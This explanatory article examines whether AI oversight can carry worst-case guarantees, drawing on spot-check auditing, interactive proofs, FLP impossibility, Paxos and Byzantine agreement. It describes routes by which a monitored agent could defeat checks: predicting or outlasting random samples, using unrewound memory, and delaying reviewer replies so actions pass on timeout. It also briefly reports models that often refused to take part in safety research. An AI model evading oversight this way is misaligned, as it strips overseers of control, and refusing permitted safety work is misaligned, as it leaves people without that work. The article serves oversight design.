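# Oversight guarantees that hold against AI agents of any capability

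## What does it mean for oversight to be safe against an agent of any capability?

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking what the system produces or does, and blocking whatever fails the check. People review answers, run software that inspects actions before they take effect, and have weaker AI models grade the work of stronger ones. Nearly all such methods depend on the system not being too capable, because reviewers catch only the errors they can recognise and filters stop only the tricks their designers thought of. Theoretical computer scientists are used to a stronger kind of assurance, a proof that a set of rules keeps working whatever an opponent can compute or devise. In distributed computing, for instance, they prove that protocols are safe under an adversarial scheduler, an imagined opponent that decides the order and delay of every message. There is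 a small but growing literature on whether AI oversight can have proofs of this kind, and what trade-offs they would involve.

The overseer is a person, a program or a weaker model that checks what an AI system does and can reject or block it. The monitored agent is the AI system being checked. The protocol is the fixed set of rules that specifies who sends what to whom, what the overseer checks, and when the overseer accepts an answer or action.

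A worst-case proof treats the agent as an adversary without implying that it is hostile. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008), a paper on auditing elections, justifies this approach by arguing that a cheat will look for the errors that are hardest to detect, so an audit that catches the worst fraud also catches any other error large enough to change the result. An unbounded adversary has no limit on its computation or cleverness, but is still limited in what it can observe and affect.

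### A check that intelligence does not help to pass

Suppose the agent hands over 1,000 answers, and the overseer stores them where the agent can no longer alter them. Fifty of the answers, or 5%, are false. The overseer now draws 100 of the 1,000 positions at random, checks those answers, and rejects the whole batch on finding a single false one. The first draw hits a true answer with probability 950/1,000. If it does, 949 true answers remain among 999, so the next draw is slightly more likely to find an error, and so on. The chance of missing every error is therefore

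(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (851/901) ≤ 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. (The exact product is nearer 0.45%.)

This calculation does not depend on the agent's intelligence. Once the number of false answers is fixed, the agent can only choose where to put them, and a uniformly random sample is equally likely to miss any set of 50 positions. Even unlimited computing power would therefore not help the agent avoid detection.

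The bound holds only if the overseer can recognise a false answer when inspecting it. If the agent can write falsehoods that survive inspection, they count as true in the calculation, and the bound again depends on the agent's capability. The bound also depends on the number of false answers. An agent that gives ten escapes detection about 35% of the time, and an agent that gives one escapes 90% of the time. The protocol is therefore a poor choice if a single error could be ruinous.

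Spot checks can reliably catch large corruptions in data but usually miss small ones. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use them to let a client test whether an untrusted server still holds a file. If the server has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, 460 random checks detect it with probability above 99%, and the number of checks needed hardly depends on the file's size. A change to one byte will usually go undetected. They therefore store the file with an error-correcting code, so that the client can repair small corruptions and only large, detectable ones do harm. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take a similar approach to AI oversight in *How to Avoid Debate*. In one of the two settings they study, they assume that the computation's output stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments or database entries it uses are wrong.

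### What the agent can compute and what it can reach

The spot check fails if the agent knows the sample in advance or can change its answers after the draw. In the first case, it can put its 50 false answers among the 900 that nobody will check. In the second, it can correct any false answers the overseer picked. Either way, it is certain to pass. Even a weak agent could do this, whereas an unbounded adversary with neither advantage could not reliably pass.

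Election auditors have dealt with the same problem with paper ballots. Calandrino and colleagues note that even partial knowledge, such as a bias in how officials select ballots, may be enough to hide fraud, and they advise officials to commit irrevocably to all the results before generating the random seed for the sample. Orange County does something close to this. According to the Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, members of the public help to roll ten-sided dice, and a published program turns the resulting 20-digit number into the list of ballots to audit. A list generated from a short seed is only pseudorandom, so an opponent with unlimited computation could try every possible seed beforehand and look for ballots that are selected less often than they should be. Whether the search would find anything useful depends on the program, but with a pseudorandom list the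 0.6% bound no longer follows from counting alone.

So capability has to be distinguished from access. An agent's capability is what it can work out with its computing power, knowledge and inventiveness, while its access is what it can see, remember and change. Distributed computing already makes this distinction. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists five choices that a designer makes about an opponent after settling the network and the number of parties that can be corrupted. These are the opponent's computing power, how badly a corrupted party may misbehave, whether the opponent picks its victims in advance or as it goes along, how much it sees, and whether it can move from one victim to another. At the greatest level of visibility, the opponent reads every message and the internal state of every participant. Abraham remarks that often the only thing such an opponent cannot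 do is predict coins that nobody has tossed yet, and the spot check relies on this limit.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. In its protocol, the overseer saves a snapshot of the agent's state, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks the next one. The agent never learns what the other questions were, so its answers cannot depend on them, much as if it had written down all its answers beforehand. For the computations the paper covers, even an agent with unlimited computing power can get a wrong output accepted with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol lowers that bound. But Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the agent has external storage that the overseer does not rewind, such as a notepad.

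A guarantee against agents of any capability assumes limits on the agent's access but not on its capability. A capable agent might use its capability to gain access that the designers thought it lacked. No theorem of this type rules that out, so engineers have to establish the limits on access by other means.

### Four strengths of guarantee

Under most oversight guarantees, the probability of a bad outcome is at most some small number for every strategy in some set. The strength of a guarantee depends mainly on which strategies the set includes.

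The widest set contains every possible strategy. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition for a protocol in which a strong, untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whichever prover it faces. Cryptographers call this statistical soundness. The spot check's guarantee is equally strong. Abraham observes that protocols with statistical soundness stay secure indefinitely.

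A computational guarantee covers only strategies that run in feasible time, which theorists usually define as a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size. Chen and colleagues prove both statistical and computational guarantees. The computational guarantee is weaker, but for computations that tolerate some wrong inputs, its protocol needs only a constant number of rounds, while the number of rounds in the statistical protocols grows with the depth of the computation. It also depends on the assumption that certain problems are hard for the agent, and users have to raise the security settings from time to time because computation gets cheaper.

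An equilibrium guarantee makes an assumption about the agent's motives but may not limit its computing power. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) studies a model, introduced by Azar and Micali in 2012, in which the prover maximises its expected reward and is neither honest nor malicious. The verifier sets the rewards so that every reward-maximising message leads to the right answer. The model doesn't limit the prover's intelligence, but it does need a prover clever enough to find the best message. When the number of rounds is fixed, the model can handle more problems than ordinary interactive proofs can, including a whole hierarchy of problems about counting solutions.

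There are decent reasons to settle for this weaker guarantee. *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols* argues that requiring security against any behaviour can be too strict, because some violations are achievable only if other players act irrationally. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* describes a related middle ground, in which parties will cheat only if nobody catches them, and suggests that many businesses and governments behave this way. This kind of guarantee is difficult to apply to an AI agent because somebody has to know what the agent wants. In Musatov and Potapov's general model, the gap in expected reward between the best message and the next best may be exponentially small, so an agent with even a slight outside interest in the wrong answer could find it worth lying. Some later versions of the model have much larger gaps. The equilibria of a game also need not coincide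 with sound protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in one simple game, where the prover sends a single message and the verifier decides, equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

The narrowest guarantee covers only attackers no better than those already tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed instance of sabotage of safety research. This is useful evidence about those models on those tasks, but not about a model that is better at sabotage or at hiding it. Training a checker raises the same difficulty. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that machine learning mostly minimises average error, so a trained verifier can be right on most programs even though a prover could still fool it with some incorrect ones.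 A safety-critical use needs a low chance of error on every program, including the one the prover would choose.

Of these four guarantees, the one over all strategies includes the other three. Neither the computational guarantee nor the equilibrium guarantee includes the other, because only the computational one covers a malicious agent of modest power, and only the equilibrium one covers a self-interested agent of unlimited power.

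### The protocol that blocks everything

A guarantee also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction by modeling a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The overseer never accepts a batch with 50 or more false answers" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at an identifiable moment. "The overseer eventually reaches a decision" is a liveness property,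 because however long the overseer has taken, it could still decide later.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any requirement, the safety property is the smallest one that contains it. Some runs may satisfy this safety property but fail the requirement. At every point in such a run, the requirement could still be met, but it never is. The liveness property excludes exactly these runs, so the intersection of the two properties is the original requirement.

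Safety alone is easy to prove. An overseer that rejects every answer and blocks every action never accepts a false answer or allows a harmful action, however intelligent the agent is, but it is also useless. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Computer Things, 2020), a newsletter article for programmers, makes the general claim that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. This is slightly too strong, because the article also counts deadlines as safety properties and an idle system misses every deadline, but it is true of plain prohibitions.

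The definition of an interactive proof closes this loophole by requiring completeness as well as soundness, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim usually succeeds. Hammond and Adam-Day write ε_c for the chance of rejecting a true claim from the honest prover and ε_s for the chance of accepting a false one, and they require ε_c + ε_s < 1. A verifier that always rejects fails this requirement because it has ε_s = 0 and ε_c = 1. A verifier that ignores the claim and accepts with probability p also fails, since its error rates are 1 − p and p, so a verifier has to learn something from the exchange to get the sum below 1.

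Completeness applies only to an honest prover, because an adversarial agent can always decline to do useful work and no protocol can extract a correct answer from an agent that will not give one. The realistic target is therefore safety against every agent, and usefulness only with a cooperative one. A model that refuses a task leaves it undone without sabotaging it. Souly and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when two of the models they tested frequently refused to take part in safety-relevant research.

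### The question in alignment writing

The question also arises in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page on the website Arbital last updated in April 2016, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. If the system would then do something terrible, Yudkowsky counts that as a bug now, however remote the scenario. He compares it to a rocket whose engines would explode under a rare alignment of four planets. NASA engineers would not be reassured that the planetary alignment was a century away, because the explosion shows that the code handles some general case wrongly.

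The reasoning is that people find it hard to put confident limits on what an advanced agent can do or how fast it can do it, so a safety case should not depend on guesses about those limits. A plan for programmers to watch for sudden gains in power and press a pause button works only if they can react in time to every gain. Yudkowsky would rather have the system pause itself whenever it acquires a new capability and wait for approval.

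The omnipotence test is harder to meet than a proof against an unbounded adversary in one respect, because it also removes the limits on the agent's access. No oversight protocol works without those limits, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can make the check come out clean. The test is easier in another respect, because the agent need not be hostile. Yudkowsky wants an agent that never looks for a way to harm its makers. He ranks barriers against a hostile agent as a second line of defence, to hold if possible while the agent has "realistic amounts of power". Worst-case oversight is an attempt to make those barriers hold however powerful the agent is.

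*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) defines three kinds of robustness that any proposal can be checked for. A design is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being weak, and robust to scaling down if it fails gracefully when the AI is less capable than planned. It is robust to relative scale if it does not need its parts to be about equally strong. Garrabrant gives the example of a system in which one component suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If only the first becomes stronger, it may find plans that exploit the second's weaknesses. Oversight of a strong agent by a weak overseer has this imbalance from the start.

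One commenter on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* called safety under an arbitrarily large gap between subsystems a nice but ambitious property, and doubted that it mattered much if designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is still safe. The reply was that a system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or shut down. Garrabrant accepted that people may have to build systems that are not robust to scale, and asked only that they do so knowingly.

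## How does distributed computing stay safe under an adversarial scheduler, and what does it give up?

Distributed computing is the study of programs that run on separate machines and coordinate by sending messages. Networks delay messages unpredictably, and an adversarial scheduler models the worst-case delays. One of the field's most studied problems is consensus, in which several machines must agree on a decision. Consensus protocols can ensure that the machines never disagree, whatever the scheduler does, but they give up any guarantee that the machines will ever decide.

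### The consensus problem

Databases that run on several machines face this problem daily. When a transaction ends, either every machine must install its results or every machine must discard them, because otherwise the copies of the data no longer match. Write 1 for "install" and 0 for "discard". Each machine, or process, starts with a preferred value called its input, exchanges messages with the others, and makes a decision that it can't take back. A protocol solves consensus if it meets three requirements:

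- Agreement: no two processes decide differently.
- Validity: the decision is the input of some process. This rules out a protocol that always answers 0.
- Termination: every process that keeps running eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property.

How hard this is depends on what the designer can assume about timing. In the asynchronous model, messages can take arbitrarily long and arrive out of order, and processes run at any speed and share no clock. A process that has received no messages from another therefore can't determine whether the other has crashed or is just slow.

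Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol in this model can guarantee all three requirements if even one process may crash. The theorem is known as FLP, after their initials. Its assumptions favor the protocol designer in every respect except timing. The network delivers every message exactly once and uncorrupted. The faulty process can only stop, whereas one with a Byzantine fault could also send false messages. The processes may have unlimited memory and infinitely many internal states, so making them more intelligent would not help. The theorem holds even if termination requires only that some process eventually decide.

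### How the scheduler postpones the decision

The proof tracks the configuration of the system, meaning the internal state of every process plus all the messages in transit. In one step, the scheduler picks a process and delivers one waiting message to it, or none. The process then computes and sends messages of its own. Since processes are deterministic, the scheduler's choices settle everything that happens after the start.

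A configuration is bivalent if the processes could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on what the scheduler does next. It is 0-valent if only 0 is still possible, and 1-valent if only 1 is. If the scheduler can keep the system bivalent forever, no process ever decides, because once any process has decided, agreement rules out the other value.

The proof first shows that some starting configuration is bivalent. Suppose that, with three processes, every start were 0-valent or 1-valent. By validity, the inputs 000 lead to 0 and the inputs 111 lead to 1. If the inputs change one at a time, from 000 to 001 to 011 to 111, the outcome must flip at some step, say between 001 and 011, which differ only in the middle process's input. If the middle process stays silent from the start, the other two must still decide, because the protocol tolerates one crash. They have the same inputs and can receive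 the same messages in both cases, so they can reach the same decision in both, although one start was supposed to lead only to 0 and the other only to 1. At least one of the two starts must therefore be bivalent.

The harder step shows that the scheduler can always get from one bivalent configuration to another without withholding any message forever. Let *m* be a message waiting for process *p*. The claim is that the scheduler can take some finite number of other steps, then deliver *m*, and arrive at a bivalent configuration. Suppose this were false, so that delivering *m* always settled the outcome, whenever it happened. Both outcomes are still possible, so delivery leads to 0 at some moments and to 1 at others. There must then be two configurations, a single step apart, where delivering *m* in the earlier one leads to 0 and delivering it in the later one leads to 1 (or the reverse, which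 works the same way). Call the step between them *e*. There are two possibilities:

- If *e* happens at a process other than *p*, the order of the two steps makes no difference. Delivering *m* and then taking step *e* gives the same configuration as taking *e* and then delivering *m*. But the first order passes through a configuration from which only 0 can follow, and the second ends in one from which only 1 can follow.
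- If *e* happens at *p* itself, let *p* fall silent just before it. The others must allow for a crash, so eventually one of them decides. But *p* was only slow. The scheduler can now wake it and deliver *m* straight away, which leads to 0, or take step *e* first, which leads to 1. Both outcomes are still open after a process has made an irrevocable decision, which contradicts agreement.

The scheduler can now put the processes in a queue and serve them in turn. For each process, it runs whatever other steps are needed first, then delivers the process's oldest message, leaving the system in a bivalent configuration. If it repeats this forever, every process keeps running and receives every message sent to it, but none ever decides.

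No process crashes in this endless run. The protocol fails because it has to allow for the possibility of a crash. The run doesn't violate agreement, since no process decides anything. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain the dilemma facing the remaining servers when one goes silent. If they decide without the silent server, it may already have received the message that settled the decision the other way. They can avoid this by not deciding, but then they fail to terminate.

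According to Fischer and colleagues, every asynchronous commit protocol for databases has a "window of vulnerability", a period when one delayed process can make all the others wait indefinitely. They also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies later, even though no process knows in advance which ones are dead.

### How clever the scheduler has to be

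In the FLP model, the scheduler knows the protocol and every process's memory, and has no limit on its computation. Aspnes, Dolev and Hendin (2025), in *Computational Obfuscations and Random Oracles for Derandomizing Asynchronous Consensus*, asked how much computation it needs to defeat a protocol. They studied protocols in which processes communicate through shared memory and must always decide within *s* steps. If each process needs at most *t* units of computing time, a simple program can find, in time proportional to *s* × *t*, a schedule that makes two processes decide differently. This is about *s* times the work of a single process, so even an opponent with little computing power could do it if it controlled the timing.

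This theorem, from Aspnes and colleagues, also shows that if a designer requires a decision by a fixed step, the processes will disagree in some run. FLP instead covers protocols whose processes never disagree, and shows that some run never ends.

One protocol hides the information that the scheduler needs behind cryptographic puzzles, so that finding a bad schedule takes more computation than taking part honestly. This makes deterministic consensus possible against a scheduler with limited computing power, but one with unlimited computing power would still defeat the protocol.

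### Three ways to get a decision

Fischer and colleagues did not think their theorem made consensus hopeless in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing or weakening the requirement, for example to termination with probability 1, and researchers have done both.

Real networks usually deliver messages on time, with occasional bad spells. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) models these conditions, called **partial synchrony**, as a game between a protocol designer and an adversary. In one version, message delay has a limit, but the adversary chooses it after seeing the protocol. In another, the designer knows the limit, but it applies only from some moment that the adversary picks. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all. Consensus is possible in both versions if fewer than half of the processes can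 crash. In the simplest form of the second version, *N* processes exchange messages in numbered rounds, and all those that never crash decide within 4(*N* + 1) rounds after the network becomes reliable. The network only has to stay reliable until they decide.

A protocol that works in the second version can't violate agreement, even if the network never starts delivering messages on time. If two processes disagreed at some moment, the network could still become timely afterwards. The protocol is supposed to handle any such run, but it would already have failed in this one. So agreement can't depend on timing, although termination does.

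Dwork and colleagues also warn against guessing a limit on delay and treating any process that exceeds it as faulty. If the guess is too low, the protocol may soon count every process as faulty, and the definition of consensus allows faulty processes to disagree.

**Randomisation.** Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, left the network fully asynchronous and let the processes toss coins. Suppose there are *N* processes, of which at most *t* can crash, with *t* less than half of *N*. Each round works as follows:

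1. Every process broadcasts its current preference and waits for *N* − *t* such messages. It can't safely wait for more, because the other *t* processes may have crashed.
2. If more than *N*/2 of those messages contain the same value, the process broadcasts that it has seen a majority for that value. Otherwise it broadcasts that it has not. It again waits for *N* − *t* messages.
3. If more than *t* of these messages report a majority for a value, the process decides on that value. If at least one does, the process adopts the value as its preference. If none does, it picks a new preference by tossing a coin.

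Two majorities always overlap, so processes never report majorities for different values in the same round. If one process decides on a value, it has seen more than *t* reports of a majority for that value. Every other process misses at most *t* messages, so it sees at least one of those reports and adopts the same value. All of them then decide on that value in the next round. This argument doesn't depend on the coin flips, so agreement holds however they land.

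The processes need the coins to terminate. In every undecided round, there is some chance that all the tosses match, so the probability that the processes stay undecided forever is zero. The scheduler may know the system's entire state and history, but it can't foresee the next toss, much as the agent in a spot check can't foresee the sample. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) later gave the full proof.

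The wait may be long, since Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of processes, though it stays constant if *t* is at most about the square root of *N*. In *Distributed Consensus*, Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five processes and one fault and found that the number of rounds was surprisingly low. But average performance in a simulation is weak evidence of how the protocol would perform against a scheduler that is trying to cause delay.

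**Failure detectors.** Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), give each process a list of the other processes that it suspects have crashed. The list can be wrong, and processes can be added and removed indefinitely. If a majority of processes survive, two conditions are enough for consensus. Each crashed process must eventually be suspected permanently by at least one working process, and there must eventually be a working process that no other working process ever suspects again.

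Most systems build failure detectors from timeouts. Each process regularly announces that it is alive, and the others suspect it if an announcement is late. If the announcement then arrives, they stop suspecting the process and wait longer next time. In a fully asynchronous network, such a detector may never meet the second condition, because the scheduler can keep delaying announcements past the longer timeouts. Chandra and Toueg designed their protocols so that a detector that never stops making mistakes can prevent the processes from deciding but can't make them decide on different values.

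Current protocols still use these methods. *Odontoceti* (2025), which presents a new protocol, notes that many asynchronous protocols rely on randomness to terminate, while deterministic protocols for partially synchronous networks have to use timeouts.

### Paxos

Paxos is a widely used consensus protocol that keeps agreement under any timing. Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, builds it up from the simplest possible design, in which a single process called an acceptor picks the first value anyone proposes to it. This never produces a disagreement, but if the acceptor crashes, everything stops. Paxos therefore uses several acceptors, and the group has chosen a value once a majority of them have accepted the same proposal. Each proposal has its own number, and a proposer works in two phases:

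1. The proposer picks a number *n* and asks a majority of acceptors to promise to ignore proposals numbered below *n*. Each acceptor that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if there is one.
2. If a majority promise, the proposer asks acceptors to accept a value under number *n*. If any of them reported an earlier proposal, the proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it can use its own. An acceptor agrees unless it has since promised to ignore number *n*.

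Suppose there are five acceptors, A to E, and A, B and C have accepted "release" as proposal 1. A second proposer tries to get "block" chosen and contacts C, D and E with proposal number 2. Any two majorities of five share at least one member. Here that member is C, which reports that it accepted "release". The second proposer must then propose "release" too, so the decision does not change.

Suppose instead that only A had accepted proposal 1 when the network stalled. C, D and E have nothing to report, so the second proposer can propose "block". These three have promised to ignore proposal 1. However late the first proposer's delayed requests arrive, at most A and B can accept them, and two out of five is not a majority.

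The scheduler can still prevent a decision. One proposer gets promises for number 1, but before it can finish, another gets promises for number 2, so the acceptors ignore number 1. The first proposer tries again with number 3, and this can repeat forever. Systems usually avoid this by electing one proposer as leader, but Lamport points out that FLP forces any reliable election method to use randomness or real time. *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), the original account of Paxos, presents the algorithm as the history of a Greek parliament, whose legislators have hourglass timers for this reason. If the election fails and two processes both believe they are the leader, progress may stop but agreement still holds.

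Paxos is safe under any timing, provided that acceptors remember their promises after a crash and never send false messages. An acceptor that sends false messages could make different promises to different proposers, and tolerating such acceptors takes a different protocol with more participants.

### How far the analogy with oversight goes

FLP applies directly to some oversight systems. Suppose three approval programs at different sites decide whether an AI agent's action goes ahead. Each controls part of the system, and all three parts have to follow the same verdict, so the programs must solve consensus. If the programs are deterministic, the network can delay messages without limit, and one site may fail, no protocol can guarantee that the programs will reach a verdict and never contradict each other.

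A single overseer judging one agent doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to reach agreement with anyone. It can read the agent's proposal and reject it immediately. The hard part is judging correctly, which FLP doesn't cover. No known theorem reduces oversight to consensus. One of the closest formal links is in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, which models alignment as a group of agents communicating until they approximately agree on a set of objectives. But its lower bounds are on how much the agents have to communicate, and they don't cover what a scheduler can do to the agents.

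Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, warns that FLP rules out solving only one problem in one system model, and that people should be careful about extending it to others. Letting processes toss coins, a small change to the model, makes the problem solvable.

Agreement also doesn't make a verdict right. If an agent fools all three approval programs, they will unanimously approve a harmful action even with a perfect consensus protocol. The scheduler in FLP controls only when messages arrive, whereas a monitored agent also writes some of them. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which three large language models (LLMs) answered a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. The majority answer was wrong. It was also unstable, because the models often changed their answers after reading each other's reasoning. Standard consensus protocols, however, assume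 that a participant's decision is final.

AI reviewers may also fail to agree even when the network is perfect. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small language model could settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. No copy was malicious or had a preference about which number won. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models and 15.8% for the smaller, so stronger models may well do better. The network was synchronous, so FLP can't explain these failures. Few groups settled on a bad value. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions, which are less dangerous for an overseer that blocks by default.

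That default gives oversight an advantage over consensus. In consensus, neither 0 nor 1 is a safe guess, because another process may already have decided the other way, whereas blocking an action is usually safe whatever the other reviewers think. If a gate opens only when two of three reviewers have sent signed approvals, the reviewers don't need to agree to block an action, because it stays blocked until the approvals arrive. The consensus problem returns if a rejection also has to be final, for example because other systems start undoing the agent's work as soon as they receive it. It also returns if engineers replace a single overseer with several copies to keep the service running when one crashes, and the copies have to give consistent verdicts.

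Distributed computing therefore offers AI oversight a design rule rather than a theorem. Safety should hold under any timing, and only progress should depend on assumptions. The paper by Dwork and colleagues won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize, and DISC (2007), a distributed computing conference, credited it with helping to establish that systems can stay safe at all times and make progress during stable periods.

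Some designers of AI systems already follow this rule. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes an architecture for groups of AI agents in which no action takes effect without agreement, however late messages are. The architecture guarantees eventual agreement only if the network is partially synchronous and the number of faults stays within a limit. According to the paper, it has no mechanism for recovering from a period of asynchrony, so for now its progress guarantee is assumed rather than proved.

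### A reviewer who does not answer

Suppose an agent asks to run an action, and the overseer forwards the request to a human reviewer but gets no reply within ten minutes. The reviewer may be busy, or something may have cut them off, possibly the agent itself. The overseer can't tell which, but it still has to decide what to do.

If a timeout blocks the action, no action runs without approval. This holds however long the delay and whatever its cause, provided the agent can't forge an approval or bypass the overseer. The ten-minute limit affects only how much useful work gets done. If the limit is too short, the overseer can lengthen it, as a failure detector does, and the agent can resubmit the request.

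If the system allows the action on timeout, safety depends on every objection arriving within ten minutes. This assumes a known limit on message delay, which the asynchronous model does not have. Anyone who can delay one message for long enough can get any action through without having to fool the reviewer. An agent needs only access to do this, such as some influence over the reviewer's workload or connection.

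The difference between the two rules can be hard to see in ordinary operation. If reviewers miss the deadline for 1% of requests, about ten of every 1,000 actions will time out under either rule. Blocking delays those ten, most of them probably harmless, while allowing runs them unchecked. Under the allowing rule, an adversary that can cause delays can therefore choose which actions run without review.

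Blocking on timeout lets whoever controls the delays halt all work. If that is the agent, little has changed, since an agent can always refuse to work. An outage or an outside attacker is a bigger concern, and the natural response is to appoint a substitute reviewer. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the danger of doing this with database servers, where if the original server was only slow, the system may end up with two servers acting as the primary. Chandra and Toueg recount that Isis, an early toolkit for fault-tolerant systems, avoided this by forcing any wrongly suspected process to crash. An overseer can avoid it less drastically by numbering its appointments, as Paxos numbers proposals, and ignoring verdicts from any reviewer it has replaced. A single overseer can do this alone, but several overseers would first have to agree on who the current reviewer is.

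The rule "block on timeout" also works only if doing nothing is safe. If an agent is steering a vehicle, blocking its next command could cause a crash. A deadline such as "respond within one second" is a safety property, and no protocol can meet it if the scheduler can delay every message. Designers then need a fallback that works without any message from the reviewer, such as braking to a stop, and they have to check in advance that the fallback is safe.

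## How many untrustworthy parties can a protocol tolerate, and do the thresholds hold for AI models?

Paxos keeps working when some machines crash, but it can fail if a machine sends false messages. A party with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling one party "release" and another "block". Some protocols tolerate such parties if there are few enough of them, and those that use no cryptography do so however clever the corrupt parties are. This makes them attractive for overseeing AI with AI, with several models checking each action and the majority deciding. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so if one checker misjudges an action, most of them may well misjudge it.

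### Why three parties cannot handle one liar

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that *n* parties exchanging unsigned messages can agree despite *f* Byzantine parties only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. The smallest case where agreement is impossible has three parties, one of whom lies. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about generals besieging a city, some of whom are traitors.

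Suppose a lead overseer, A, orders two others, B and C, to release or block an agent's work. If B and C are both honest, they must follow the same order. If A is honest, every honest receiver must follow A's order. B and C can tell each other what they heard before they act. Any one of the three may be the liar:

- **C lies.** A orders "release", but C tells B that A said "block". B must release, because A is honest.
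- **B lies.** A orders "block", but B tells C that A said "release". C must block, because A is honest.
- **A lies.** A tells B "release" and C "block". B and C truthfully report what they heard.

When A lies, B hears "release" from A and "block" from C. B would hear the same if A were honest and C lied, so B has to release. C hears "block" from A and "release" from B, as it would if only B lied, so C has to block. The two honest overseers, B and C, therefore follow different orders.

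More rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can keep its story consistent by running copies of the honest program with different inputs. This takes no ingenuity. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust such informal arguments and refer them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some protocol let six parties agree even if two of them lie. Three overseers could then run it, each simulating two of the six parties. A single corrupt overseer would control only two simulated parties, so the three overseers could still agree. But that is impossible, so no such protocol exists. The same argument works for any group of 3*f* parties with *f* liars.

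Four parties can tolerate one liar. A sends an order to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. Each then follows the majority of its three reports, or blocks if there is no majority. If D lies, B has two true reports and one false one. If A lies, B, C and D are all honest, so they hold the same three reports and make the same decision. With more liars, the parties also have to relay what others told them, which takes *f* + 1 rounds for *f* liars and a rapidly growing number of messages.

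This argument holds however much computing power the adversary has, because an adversary in control of D can only send false reports, and the true ones outnumber them. The protocol does assume limits on the adversary's access. Every message between honest parties must arrive intact, and the receiver must know who sent it and be able to tell when a message is missing. Detecting a missing message requires a known limit on delay, which the FLP model does not have.

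### How the threshold moves

If A signs every order and nobody can forge A's signature, a lying C can't convince B that A said "block". If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C exchange them, see that A is corrupt, and fall back on "block". Lamport and colleagues give a protocol of this kind that works with any number of liars, and *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1983) reduces the number of messages from exponential to polynomial.

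The higher threshold again depends on a limit on capability. Roughgarden (2021), in the lecture notes *Foundations of Blockchains*, says Byzantine parties can do anything "other than break cryptography", but an adversary with unbounded computing power could break ordinary digital signatures. Signatures also guarantee only that honest parties agree on what A ordered, however many liars there are. If the parties are voting, a corrupt majority still wins.

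**Secure joint computation.** Several parties may want to compute something from their private inputs without revealing them. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (1988) that they can compute any function this way if each pair has a private channel and fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt. This holds even if the corrupt parties have unlimited computing power.

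The method relies on secret sharing. Suppose there are four parties and one is corrupt. To share a secret number, its owner draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, then gives each party a share, which is the line's height at a different point. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, so each share on its own is completely random. One share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has, because for every possible secret there is a line that matches that share.

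The parties pool their shares to recover the secret. If one of them reports a false share, the other three shares still fall on the true line, while any other line passes through at most two of the four points. With three parties, the true line would pass through only two points, and a false line could also pass through two.

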